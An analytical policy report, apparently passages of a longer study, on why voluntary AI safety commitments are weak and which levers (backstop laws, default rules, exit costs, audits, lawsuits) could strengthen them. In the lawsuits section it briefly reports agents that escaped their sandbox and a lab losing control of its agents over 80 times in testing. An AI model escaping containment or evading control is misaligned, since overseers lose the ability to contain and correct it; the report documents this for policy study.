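The EU code scores far higher than the other eight texts, which average just under 3. The Paris declaration had the most varied signatories. Besides governments and companies, an early list included four civil society groups, among them LawZero and SaferAI, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026).

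### The five predictions

Prediction 1, that texts are stronger where a law is likelier, rests on one case. The EU code is the strongest text and the only one whose signatories would have faced a law on the same subject anyway. Among the other eight texts, the threat of a law explains little. The Seoul text scored 5 although its hosts threatened no law, while the September accord scored 2 at a time when the Senate at least had a bill. The benefit of signing doesn't explain the order of the scores either, since the accord probably offered some companies more than any earlier text. The testing framework can't count for or against the prediction while its full text is secret.

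Prediction 2 was that a text everyone must accept will suit the most reluctant signatory. The accord fits, because it left out the government testing that four of its six companies had already accepted. The EU code is also consistent with the prediction, since no lab could veto it. Seoul doesn't fit, at least on the scores. It had more signatories than the accord or the Paris declaration and is stronger than both, though it achieved this by letting each lab choose its own thresholds. For the 2023 commitments and the Dumfries House Principles, nobody outside the talks knows who resisted which terms.

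*Motivating Without Mandates* (Coglianese and Nash, 2016) reviews studies of voluntary environmental programmes and describes a related trade-off, which it calls a "participation paradox". The programmes with the greatest benefits tend to attract the fewest members, because governments attach demanding entry conditions to them. Similarly, only 9 of the 20 Seoul signatories went on to sign any part of the EU code, although some of the others may have had no models to sell in Europe.

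Prediction 3 was that clauses serving the labs appear earliest and survive longest. Testing and information sharing came first, in 2023. A promise to stop came only in 2024 and was missing from the 2026 accord. Compliance with the 2023 text also fits in part, since companies reported their models' abilities more readily than their safety evaluations. The neglected bounty clause doesn't fit, and neither does Anthropic's decision to delay its next training run, which no law required. The most important part of the prediction remains untested, because no lab has publicly had to choose between keeping to its own threshold and making a profitable release.

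Nobody has the data to test prediction 4, that compliance falls when the threat recedes. A test would require measuring compliance with the same promise before and after the threat changed. Wang and colleagues' evidence ends before the threat changed, and METR's comparisons cover only what labs wrote. Anthropic's changes to its safety policy fit the prediction only in part, because some came while Biden's executive order was still in force. The texts of 2025 and 2026 are too recent to show a decline in compliance.

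Prediction 5, that labs which fear rivals ask for binding law, fits Anthropic well and OpenAI partly. In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework that would write recent and pending state laws into national law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, but it also backs the super PACs that want to block state AI rules. The prediction doesn't fit Meta, which competes with the same companies but refused the EU code and lobbies heavily. Perhaps fear of rivals leads a lab to ask for binding law only if its leaders also think the technology is dangerous, a condition the model doesn't include.

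### Which clauses recur and which are missing

Every text except the Dumfries House Principles includes some form of testing. Most of the signed texts also include internal controls, such as the insider-threat programmes of 2023 and the accord's board committees, and some way of sharing information. The nine texts' total points on each of the five questions show where they are weakest.

| Question | Points earned, out of 18 | Texts with the full 2 points |
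|---|---|---|
| Specific and dated duty | 11 | Seoul commitments, EU code |
| Outside checks | 8 | EU code |
| Disclosure | 7 | EU code |
| Limit at which a lab must stop | 4 | None |
| Cost of breach or exit | 1 | None |

None of the texts lets anyone but the labs decide how dangerous a model must be before it has to stay unreleased. The EU code is the only one that gives a checker not chosen by any lab a firm right to see the labs' reports. None of the texts contains its own penalty for breaking it.

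The cost to the lab explains the missing limits well. An outsider who sets the limit can hold back a model, and a delay of a few weeks could cost a leading lab far more than auditors and internal teams do. Cost explains the missing penalties less well, because a lab that keeps its promise never pays one. A lab that refuses any penalty may want to stay free to change its mind, or may fear unfair accusations under vague wording. The hosts may also never have asked for penalties. A president has no general power to fine a company for breaking a pledge, though a government could write penalties into a contract.

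Only the EU code sets deadlines for reporting accidents, although meeting them takes little work. The risk for a lab is legal, because a dated report to officials could become evidence in a lawsuit. Duball notes that OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in.

The published AI texts also lack a clause that would bring them into force only once enough labs had signed. Brau and Carraro (2009), in *The Design of Voluntary Agreements in Oligopolistic Markets*, studied an industry in which signatories gain more than outsiders, but outsiders still share some of the benefit. In their model, no agreement survives unless the regulator sets a minimum number of signatories, and if enough firms join to meet that minimum, every firm joins. The AI labs signed without such a rule, which suggests that signing involved little sacrifice or that the benefits went mainly to those who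 signed.

### Rival explanations

Drafters not knowing what to require may explain part of the pattern. If it does, texts should get stricter as knowledge accumulates, whatever the threat of a law, and scores did rise from 3 to 5 to 8 up to 2025. But ignorance can't explain the accord or the Paris declaration, because the drafters of 2026 could have copied the EU code and instead produced much weaker texts. It may still explain why nobody outside the labs sets limits. Even the EU's independent experts, who had a law behind them and whose work no lab could veto, left the risk tiers to the labs. If bargaining power alone explained the outcomes, the experts should have gone further, unless the AI Act itself prevented it.

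Drafters may also copy earlier texts. The Seoul commitments repeated the eight White House promises, and the Paris declaration, in the version published by Government.nl, credits both Seoul and the G7's Hiroshima process with laying the groundwork for it. Copying explains well why the same clauses recur, but not why strict ones spread less easily than mild ones. The Paris drafters left out the promise to stop and the deadlines for incident reports, although Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had already accepted both by signing the Seoul commitments and the EU code.

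The explanation that governments themselves wanted weak rules fits the September accord best. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Other governments have moved the same way. The declaration from the 2023 Bletchley Park summit concentrated on safety, whereas the one from the 2026 New Delhi summit emphasises "industry-led voluntary measures", a position the news site MeriTalk connects with the Trump administration's.

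The explanation that a government wanted little partly overlaps with bargaining, because such a government has a low minimum in the illustrative model. The two explanations differ in whether officials get what they ask for, as a government that wanted weak rules would. Officials seem to have wanted more than they got in the 2023 commitments, the length of the US testing period, and the EU's requirement for outside testing. Legal limits could account for the EU's retreat, but the American examples look more like bargaining. There is no sign that the White House asked for anything stricter in the accord.

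A company might also sign to advertise what it already does. If so, signing changes nothing, and the company should have little trouble complying. The 2023 results lean toward this explanation, since the companies that signed first scored highest and probably had less to change. The Seoul results don't support it, because most of the labs with a safety framework wrote it after signing, and the other signatories published none. Nobody recorded what the companies were doing before they signed, so it is hard to say more. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories report after six months on what they have done, partly to show what they changed.

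Finally, some labs may want stricter rules than governments do. Anthropic's own steps score 4, higher than both texts the White House obtained in 2026, and the law Amodei outlined would score 9 if Congress passed it. This fits poorly with the simplest bargaining model, in which every extra safeguard is a loss to the lab. A model that includes rivals fits better, because a lab may welcome a rule for everyone that it would not accept alone. For example, the waiting period Anthropic wants for every lab is much longer than the one it keeps on its own. However, its leaked October draft shows that even such a lab may ask Congress for something mild.

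### How much nine texts can show

The EU code, the only text with a law behind it, came first, but this is weak evidence that the threat of a law matters. Even if the threat made no difference, the code would come first by luck one time in nine. The texts aren't independent either, because Anthropic and OpenAI took part in all seven cases, and a change in attitude at those two companies could move many scores at once. Something other than the law, such as the code's independent authors, could also have raised its score.

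The scoring is also open to bias, because anyone who scores these texts with the theory in mind knows which of them had a law behind it, and may read doubtful clauses to fit the theory. The EU code still ranks first, because a strict reader gives it 7 and a lenient one gives Seoul no more than 5. The order below it is much less certain. The testing framework could score as high as 6, depending on its secret text.

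A deeper problem is that three of the five questions favour texts with a regulator behind them. On the other two, about specific duties and limits, the EU code and the Seoul commitments both score 3 out of 4. The code's whole lead comes from outside checks, disclosure and what labs lose by leaving, and most of those points depend on the AI Office, which exists because of the AI Act. The law made labs answerable to a regulator but didn't raise the code's score on the central question of who sets the limit. That score does leave out some real differences, such as the code's safety margin and its four compulsory risks.

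Outsiders can also only estimate how strong the threat of a law was. The EU's governments gave final approval to the AI Act on the day the labs signed in Seoul, so those labs may have felt more pressure than their hosts applied. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Washington was considering giving the September accord legal force. If so, the threat behind that accord was stronger than its score reflects.

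Share prices might be a better measure. In 2009 the US House of Representatives unexpectedly passed the Waxman-Markey bill, which brought national carbon trading much closer. *Voluntary corporate climate initiatives and regulatory threat* (Ilić and Mollet, 2021) used the surprise to study how the stock market valued membership of two voluntary climate schemes. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia all have listed shares, so researchers could try the same when an AI bill next passes or fails unexpectedly.

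### Voluntary programmes in other industries

Pollution control offers larger samples. The best-studied American scheme is 33/50, in which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals by a third by 1992 and half by 1995. The EPA had already announced plans to regulate most of these chemicals. Coglianese and Nash report one estimate that taking part cut toxic releases by about 28 per cent in the first three years. A later study found that companies had made most of the reductions before the programme began, and so had joined to claim credit for them. In the chemical industry, the benefit disappeared when a researcher left out two chemicals that companies had to phase out anyway under binding rules.

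Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, found evidence that regulators rewarded 33/50 members with lighter scrutiny and that firms joined because they expected this reward, although the programme had never explicitly offered fewer inspections. An AI lab that signs the EU code in the hope of fewer questions is making a similar calculation, and in the model this reward is part of the signing benefit w.

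The expectation of a law can also be enough to make companies act voluntarily. *Voluntary climate action and credible regulatory threat* (Hsueh, 2019) compared carbon disclosure by the world's 500 largest companies between 2011 and 2015, when the EPA was introducing the Clean Power Plan. American companies acted early in anticipation of stricter rules. But disclosure costs a company relatively little, so we can learn less from this result about promises that would restrict a product.

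*Evaluating the role of EPA policy levers* (Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton, 2009) separates the effect of the threat of regulation from the effect of joining a voluntary programme. It followed 199 American metal-finishing plants, which coat and plate metal parts. In 1995 the EPA proposed strict limits on waste water from such plants. At the end of 1997 it launched a voluntary programme with the industry's trade associations, whose members promised, among other things, to halve the metals they released into air and water by 2002. The programme offered free audits and technical help. In 2001 the EPA proposed the rule again, with stricter limits.

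| Plants | Average air emissions in 1995 (pounds) | Average in 2003 (pounds) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 members | 3,464 | 3,214 | −7 per cent |
| 134 non-members | 9,805 | 4,290 | −56 per cent |

The raw figures, which make the programme look useless, are unreliable because members were cleaner to begin with and a few very dirty plants dominate the non-members' average. Brouhle and colleagues therefore controlled for size, location, past emissions and inspections, and for the chance that plants likely to cut emissions were more likely to join. Over the whole period, membership had no statistically significant effect.

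The threat of the proposed rule did lower emissions. It was measured by the share of each plant's emissions that came from chemicals the rule would cover. If that share fell by 10 percentage points more at one plant than at another, the first plant's total emissions were estimated to end up about 27 per cent lower, other things being equal. Members and non-members both responded. Part of the link is arithmetic, because a plant that cuts only the covered chemicals lowers both its share and its total. The figure is therefore better evidence that plants concentrated on the covered chemicals than of how much the proposed rule alone achieved.

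The programme's results changed after 2000. Up to then, members cut their emissions less than non-members on one of the two measures, and the difference on the other wasn't significant. Between 2000 and 2003, with the stricter proposal published, members cut more. Brouhle and colleagues suggest that an industry facing a growing threat of regulation has to show that its voluntary programme works. They also say members may have needed time to use the technical help.

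For AI, the closest parallel is that a lab may respond to a likely law whether or not it has signed an agreement, so comparing signatories with non-signatories could miss most of the threat's effect. The study is less informative about what happens once the threat is gone. In 2003 the EPA exempted metal finishers from the final rule after estimating that the rule would close half of the industry's job shops. The data end that year, too early to show whether plants let emissions rise again.

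## Which changes would produce stronger agreements

The metal-finishing plants responded to a proposed rule whether or not they had joined the voluntary programme. A government that wants a stronger AI agreement should therefore look first at what happens to labs that don't sign. It could also reward labs that sign or penalise labs that break their word. The illustrative model gives a rough idea of what each change would do. In it, the two sides sign at a level of 11p + w/2, and a lab later keeps any level up to e + 12p′.

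In the baseline, the chance of a law is 5 per cent both before and after signing, and the signing benefit and exit cost are 1 point each. The signed level is then 1.05 on the scale of 0 to 10. The lab would keep any level up to 1.6, so it honors the whole agreement, which requires very little of it.

### What each lever does in the model

| Change from the baseline | Signed level, even split | Signed level, deal-me-out | Highest level the lab would keep |
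|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.05 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Backstop: a 30 per cent chance of a law, which lasts | 3.8 | 3 | 4.6 |
| The same backstop, but the chance drops to 5 per cent after signing | 3.8 | 3 | 1.6 |
| Default rule at level 4 for labs that don't sign | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 |
| Public contracts for signatories (w = 4), which continue after a breach | 2.55 | 2 | 1.6 |
| The same contracts, which the lab loses by a breach | 2.55 | 2 | 4.6 |
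| Exit cost of 4 | 1.05 | 0.5 | 4.6 |

A backstop raises both the signed level and the kept level for as long as it lasts. With a 30 per cent chance of a law, the two sides sign at 3.8 and the lab keeps its promise. If the chance falls back to 5 per cent, perhaps after an election, the lab has reason to honor only 1.6. A legislature could prevent this by passing the law in advance, with a clause that brings it into force if labs break the agreement. Labs may respond less than the model predicts. If they respond half as strongly as predicted, as subjects did in Anbarci and Feltovich's experiment, the backstop would raise the signed level to only about 2.4.

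The chance of a federal law may already be rising. Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that Democrats won back control of Congress in the November midterms and are stressing the need to regulate AI. President Trump can veto a bill, though he has expressed some openness to more guardrails. A lab that signs an agreement in 2027 may therefore face a greater threat of federal regulation than the six companies that signed the September accord did.

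A default rule strengthens agreements more than any other single change in the table. Suppose a standard at level 4 binds every lab that doesn't sign. A lab under the rule loses 4.8 points, because the rule gives it less freedom than an agreement would. The government gets 4 points without a deal and the lab will accept up to 5.8, so they sign at 4.9. The rule alone would provide 4 of those points, and the agreement adds only 0.9. The lab keeps the agreement because breaking it would put the lab back under the rule and lose it another point.

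The AI Act is a default rule of this kind for the EU's code of practice. A tax can serve the same purpose. Brau and Carraro note that British companies that signed climate change agreements got 80 per cent off the country's climate change levy. A government could charge labs a levy on the computing they use for training and waive most of it for signatories.

Raising the signing benefit from 1 to 4 lifts the signed level to 2.55. But if the lab can break the agreement and keep its public contracts, it will honor only 1.6, so the contracts have to end when it breaks the agreement. The model also assumes the benefit is free for the government, which is true of prestige but not of money. If the government paid the lab 3 points' worth of cash, the signed level would rise by 3 and the government would be no better off. The best rewards, such as help from testers with classified knowledge, are worth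 much more to a lab than they cost the government.

An exit cost raises only the kept level. At the baseline it has no effect because the lab already keeps everything it signed. It becomes useful when another change has pushed the signed level above what the lab would otherwise keep. For example, if a government uses a backstop to get a signed level of 3.8 and the backstop then fades, an exit cost of 3.2 would keep the lab at that level. A cautious government might refuse to sign anything it expects the lab to break, and a higher exit cost would let such a government agree to stricter terms.

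Under the deal-me-out rule, some of these changes don't affect the signed level. When there is already a 30 per cent chance of a law, the level is 3 whether the signing benefit is 1 or 4. Making the law more burdensome for labs without improving safety also has no effect. If the law reduced a lab's payoff by 20 points instead of 12, an even split would rise from 3.8 to 5, but the deal-me-out level would stay at 3 because it depends only on what the government could get by leaving the talks. The default rule gives 4.9 under both an even split and deal-me-out, because it already applies while the talks continue and so changes both sides' status-quo payoffs.

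The effects of these changes can also add up. Combining a default rule at level 4 with contracts for signatories gives an agreement at level 6.4 under an even split, and the lab would comply if a breach ended the contracts.

### A minimum number of signatories

An agreement can also require a minimum number of labs to sign before it takes effect. Brau and Carraro's model of polluting firms shows when this requirement is necessary. Each signatory's effort lowers the running costs of every signatory, for example because they share what they learn. Firms outside the agreement get a fraction β of that saving. Taking part also costs each signatory a fraction δ of the saving it gets from its own effort.

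If K firms sign and each makes one unit of effort, a signatory saves K − δ and an outsider saves βK. Signatories are therefore ahead only when

K > δ / (1 − β)

If β and δ are both 0.8, the threshold is 4 signatories. With three, a signatory saves 2.2 and an outsider 2.4, so staying out is better. With five, a signatory saves 4.2 and an outsider 4, so signing is better. The real threshold is higher, because signatories also have to pay for the effort itself. The rule only has to get enough firms to sign to pass this threshold, because the others then want to join. If outsiders share the whole saving (β = 1), the threshold is infinite and nobody signs, unless the regulator also sets a target for the industry.

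Minimum participation rules are nearly universal in international environmental treaties. Brau and Carraro cite a survey of 122 of these treaties, in which only two had no such rule and 22 required every negotiating country to ratify. They know of no equivalent in agreements between companies.

The rule could help the two labs in the pacing example. Each gets 2 points if both race and 5 if both slow down, but a lab that slows down alone gets −1. If the promise to slow down takes effect only when both have signed it, a lab that signs gets 5 if its rival signs too and 2 if it doesn't. Signing can't leave it worse off, and neither lab has to slow down first. The rule doesn't remove the temptation to cheat later, when a lab could get 7 by racing secretly.

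A threshold that requires every lab to sign lets the most reluctant lab decide how strong the agreement is, while a lower threshold leaves that lab free to race. For AI, naming the labs close to the frontier is also more useful than counting signatures, since twenty small companies can't make up for the absence of one leader, but it gives each named lab a veto.

Brau and Carraro also recommend that a regulator keep membership open, because existing signatories can gain by limiting the number of members. They recommend requiring a minimum effort from each firm as well, to prevent what they call "cosmetic agreements". Within a certain range, this requirement even raises the firms' profits, partly because they produce less, as a cartel would. That finding would be awkward for labs trying to persuade an antitrust court that their agreement protects the public.

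### Audits and false accusations

A penalty deters a lab only if somebody is likely to discover the breach. With the lasting backstop in the table, a lab loses 4.6 points if its breach becomes public, so it keeps its promise of 3.8. If auditors would discover only half of all breaches, the expected loss is 2.3 and the lab does better by cheating. They would have to discover at least 83 per cent for the lab to keep its promise. An independent audit therefore makes every penalty more effective, but has no effect if nothing follows from its findings. The auditors in the September accord report to a committee of the company's own directors, so their findings may have little effect on the exit cost.

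Auditors can also accuse a lab that has done nothing wrong. A simple model posted on an online forum in 2026 includes this risk. A lab can stay out of an agreement, join and follow the rules, or join and secretly break them. The illustrative values, multiplied by 100, are these:

- Membership is worth 48 points to the lab, and following the rules costs 20.
- Cheating saves those 20 points and gains another 35, but hiding it costs 10.
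- A cheat has a 50 per cent chance of a fine, and an honest lab has a 6 per cent chance of receiving one by mistake.

Cheating therefore gains a lab 45 points and raises its chance of a fine by 44 percentage points, so only a fine above 102 deters it. An honest lab gains 28 points from membership and will join only if 6 per cent of the fine is less than that, so the fine must be below 467. Any fine between 102 and 467 makes the lab join and comply.

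That range would disappear if auditors wrongly accused an honest lab 20 per cent of the time, because deterring a cheat would take a fine above 150, and an honest lab would stay out if the fine were above 140. Low membership has a similar effect, because the value of joining rises with the share of frontier AI that the agreement covers. The example assumes 60 per cent. At 30 per cent, membership is worth only 24 points, and honest labs would join only if the fine were below 67. A minimum participation rule would help, since no lab would be subject to the fines until enough had joined to make membership worthwhile.

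Better detection is the safest improvement in this model because it deters cheating without discouraging honest labs. But the model is very simple, with one lab that decides once. It also takes the value of membership as given, while in real talks that value would depend on what the government offered.

### Lawsuits over broken promises

None of the published commitments includes a penalty for breaking it, but a court can sometimes impose one. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. In *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, Smalley (2026) reports that the suit rests on the state's Unfair Competition Law and the claim that OpenAI is a public nuisance. Bonta alleges that the company assured the public its safeguards were strong while testing dangerous models without them. According to the suit, OpenAI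 officials told his office that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

Bonta also wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the practices he calls risky, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major lab has identified.

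The size of the likely penalty matters to a lab deciding whether to keep a promise. The suit seeks $2,500 per violation. That would total $200,000, a trivial amount for a large lab, if each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, or $2.5 billion if each of a million misled customers did. Having to surrender profits could cost more than either. Until courts settle these questions, nobody can say how much the suit adds to the exit cost e.

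California's SB 53 is another source of penalties. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Hirst and Hossain) describes it as the first US law to regulate developers of frontier models. It requires large labs to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so it can turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments, and therefore the law, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was confident it had complied and that a violation could lead to millions of dollars in fines. For comparison, Anthropic takes in $5 million of revenue in about 40 minutes.

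SB 53 also has gaps. It did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Enforcement may improve. Hirst and Hossain report that Bonta plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's AI laws.

A lab that is liable for broken promises can reduce its risk by promising less. SB 53 limits this by making labs publish a framework, but a lab can still write a vague one. Proskauer's warning about false claims under the 2023 commitments raised the same problem. Liability therefore raises the level of safety that labs keep to but may lower the level they sign up to, unless a regulator also sets a minimum for what the promise must contain.

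On 12 November four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) invokes the same state law as Bonta's suit but focuses more on danger than deception.

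The complaint opens with recent incidents and then quotes the labs' own warnings. It cites Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 per cent chance that AI goes "really, really badly" and a filing in which Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If courts treat such statements as evidence against the company that makes them, labs will have a reason to stop making them, and governments will learn less about the risks.

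A court order to stop development would hurt labs more than any law now under discussion. Such an order may be unlikely, but even a small chance of one could matter. The suits can strengthen an agreement only if signing and complying protects a lab from them. The nonprofits sued companies that had signed nearly everything as well as companies that had signed much less. Suppose that lawsuits lower a lab's expected payoff by 3 points and that a legislature offered to halve that loss for labs that pass an independent audit. The signing benefit would rise by 1.5 points and the signed level by 0.75. The public would give up some of its right to sue, so the offer makes sense only if the audits are strict.

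A state lawsuit may already have led one lab to pause training. The Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June under the state's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices, seeking to hold Altman personally liable. Three months later the state sought an order barring OpenAI from building new models without outside supervision. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reports OpenAI's statement that it paused training of its most capable models after that filing. This is probably the pause that Altman and Greg Brockman described as putting OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage. The timing doesn't prove that the lawsuit caused the pause, because the Hugging Face break-in had also given OpenAI a reason to stop.

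Bot Mutiny also mentions a CBS News report on a lawsuit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. Some labs therefore face lawsuits both for going ahead and for allegedly agreeing to slow down. Only legislation can protect them from both, so a government has something valuable to offer.

### Models in which a rule misfires

Researchers have used three models of AI development to study whether safety rules have the effect regulators want. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes a company that makes a general-purpose model and a specialist business that adapts it, for example for medical use. The two agree on how to share the revenue. The maker then decides how much safety to build in, and the specialist decides how much to add. Revenue grows in proportion to the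 final level of safety, and each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it contributes.

With the simplest numbers and an equal split of revenue, each company contributes 0.25 to safety if there is no rule, for a total of 0.5, and earns about 0.19. Suppose a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, slightly less than the companies would have reached anyway. The maker can then stop investing, because the specialist has to meet the standard and still earns a small profit by doing all the work. Safety falls to 0.49, the maker's profit rises to about 0.25, and the specialist's falls to almost zero. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule of this kind lowers safety whenever the two companies share the revenue, however they divide it.

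Rules on both companies can have the opposite effect. If the maker has to reach 0.5 and the finished product has to reach 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25, more than it did without rules. The companies can't achieve this by themselves, because once the maker has invested 0.5, the specialist earns more by adding only 0.25 than by adding the other 0.5. The maker expects this and invests less. Regulation acts as a commitment device, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason companies sometimes ask for it. It also offers another explanation of prediction 5, in which companies fear unreliable partners instead of careless rivals.

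Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, doesn't find the backfire. In this model, one company sells access to its AI model to several competing businesses. Each business negotiates its own fee, invests in extra safety training, and loses money when the AI model causes an accident. A minimum standard has no effect if it is below what the market would deliver anyway, and a higher one increases investment in safety. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler costs and lack of competition between the businesses.

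In Tsoy's model, strict rules still lower profits and may cause businesses to stop using an AI model or its maker to leave the market. Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks, the main subject of the voluntary commitments. The result is reassuring about chatbots that give bad legal advice, but much less so about models that break out of a test environment.

Having governments punish all risky development faces a different objection. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two developers racing for a large prize. A developer that skips safety precautions works faster, say 1.5 times as fast, but may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has won.

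If both developers skip the precautions, they collect the prize 1.5 times as fast. As a group, they gain from this when the chance of avoiding disaster is more than 1/1.5, or 67 per cent, which means the risk of disaster is below 33 per cent. When the risk is above 78 per cent, they take precautions without any rule. Between 33 and 78 per cent, competition leads them to skip precautions even though both would be better off taking them.

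A penalty for every careless developer helps in the middle range, but it also discourages speed when the risk is low. A regulator could avoid this only if it knew the risk in advance. Han and colleagues therefore model a scheme in which developers choose whether to promise to be careful, and only those that break a promise are punished. Careful developers promise, but they take precautions only if the other developer has promised too. Carelessness becomes rarer in the middle range and remains common where the risk is low. The punishment has to be effective, or some developers will promise in order to exploit the others.

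This supports exit costs and conditional promises, but it depends on a narrow idea of what is good for the group. In the calculation, a disaster destroys only the careless developer's winnings and harms no one else. If a disaster also hurt the public, the range in which carelessness is acceptable would shrink, perhaps to nothing. The freedom to refuse also matters less when refusing can cause harm, and a lab that honestly declines to promise anything can still release a dangerous model.

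None of the three is a direct model of labs facing a government.

| Model | Who deals with whom | What they agree on | What the government does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laufer and colleagues | A model maker and a specialist business | Shares of revenue | Sets minimum levels of safety |
| Tsoy | A model maker and several competing businesses | The fee for using the model | Sets a minimum level and enforces it perfectly |
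| Han and colleagues | Two developers in a race | A promise to take precautions | May punish a broken promise |

In all three models, the government acts without negotiating, has no disagreement payoff and doesn't need anyone's consent, so the models can't predict how strict a voluntary agreement will be. They are more useful for judging what companies do once a rule or promise exists. The forum model has the same limit, since its one lab can only accept or reject terms someone else has set.

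### Whether strong levers drive labs away

A common objection to all of these levers is that labs will move abroad or refuse to take part. In bargaining terms, leaving is an outside option, which limits the level a lab will accept. If a lab would lose 6 points by leaving and gain 1 by signing, it will accept any level up to 7. The default rule produced 4.9, so the threat to leave changes nothing. If the lab would lose only 3 points by leaving, it will accept at most 4, and the government would have to settle for that or lose the lab.

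Leaving a large market would probably cost a lab a lot. Moving its headquarters wouldn't help much if the rule applies to every company that sells in the country, as the AI Act does in the EU. The objection is much stronger for a small country, because a lab could stop selling there without losing much revenue.

Refusing to sign is easier than leaving. Coglianese and Nash found that strict terms put some companies off joining environmental programmes, and Tsoy's model and the forum model both predict the same effect if rules or fines become too harsh. Refusals matter more if a government relies on rewards or exit costs, because neither applies to a lab that refuses, and the least careful labs are the most likely to refuse. Under a default rule, if a lab refuses, the government loses only the agreement's extra safeguards, which were worth 0.9 points in the example.

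Governments with small markets can raise the limit on what labs will accept by acting together, since a lab that withdrew from all of them would lose more than one that withdrew from a single country. The nine governments that signed the Paris declaration could agree to recognise the same testing standard and buy models only from labs that meet it.
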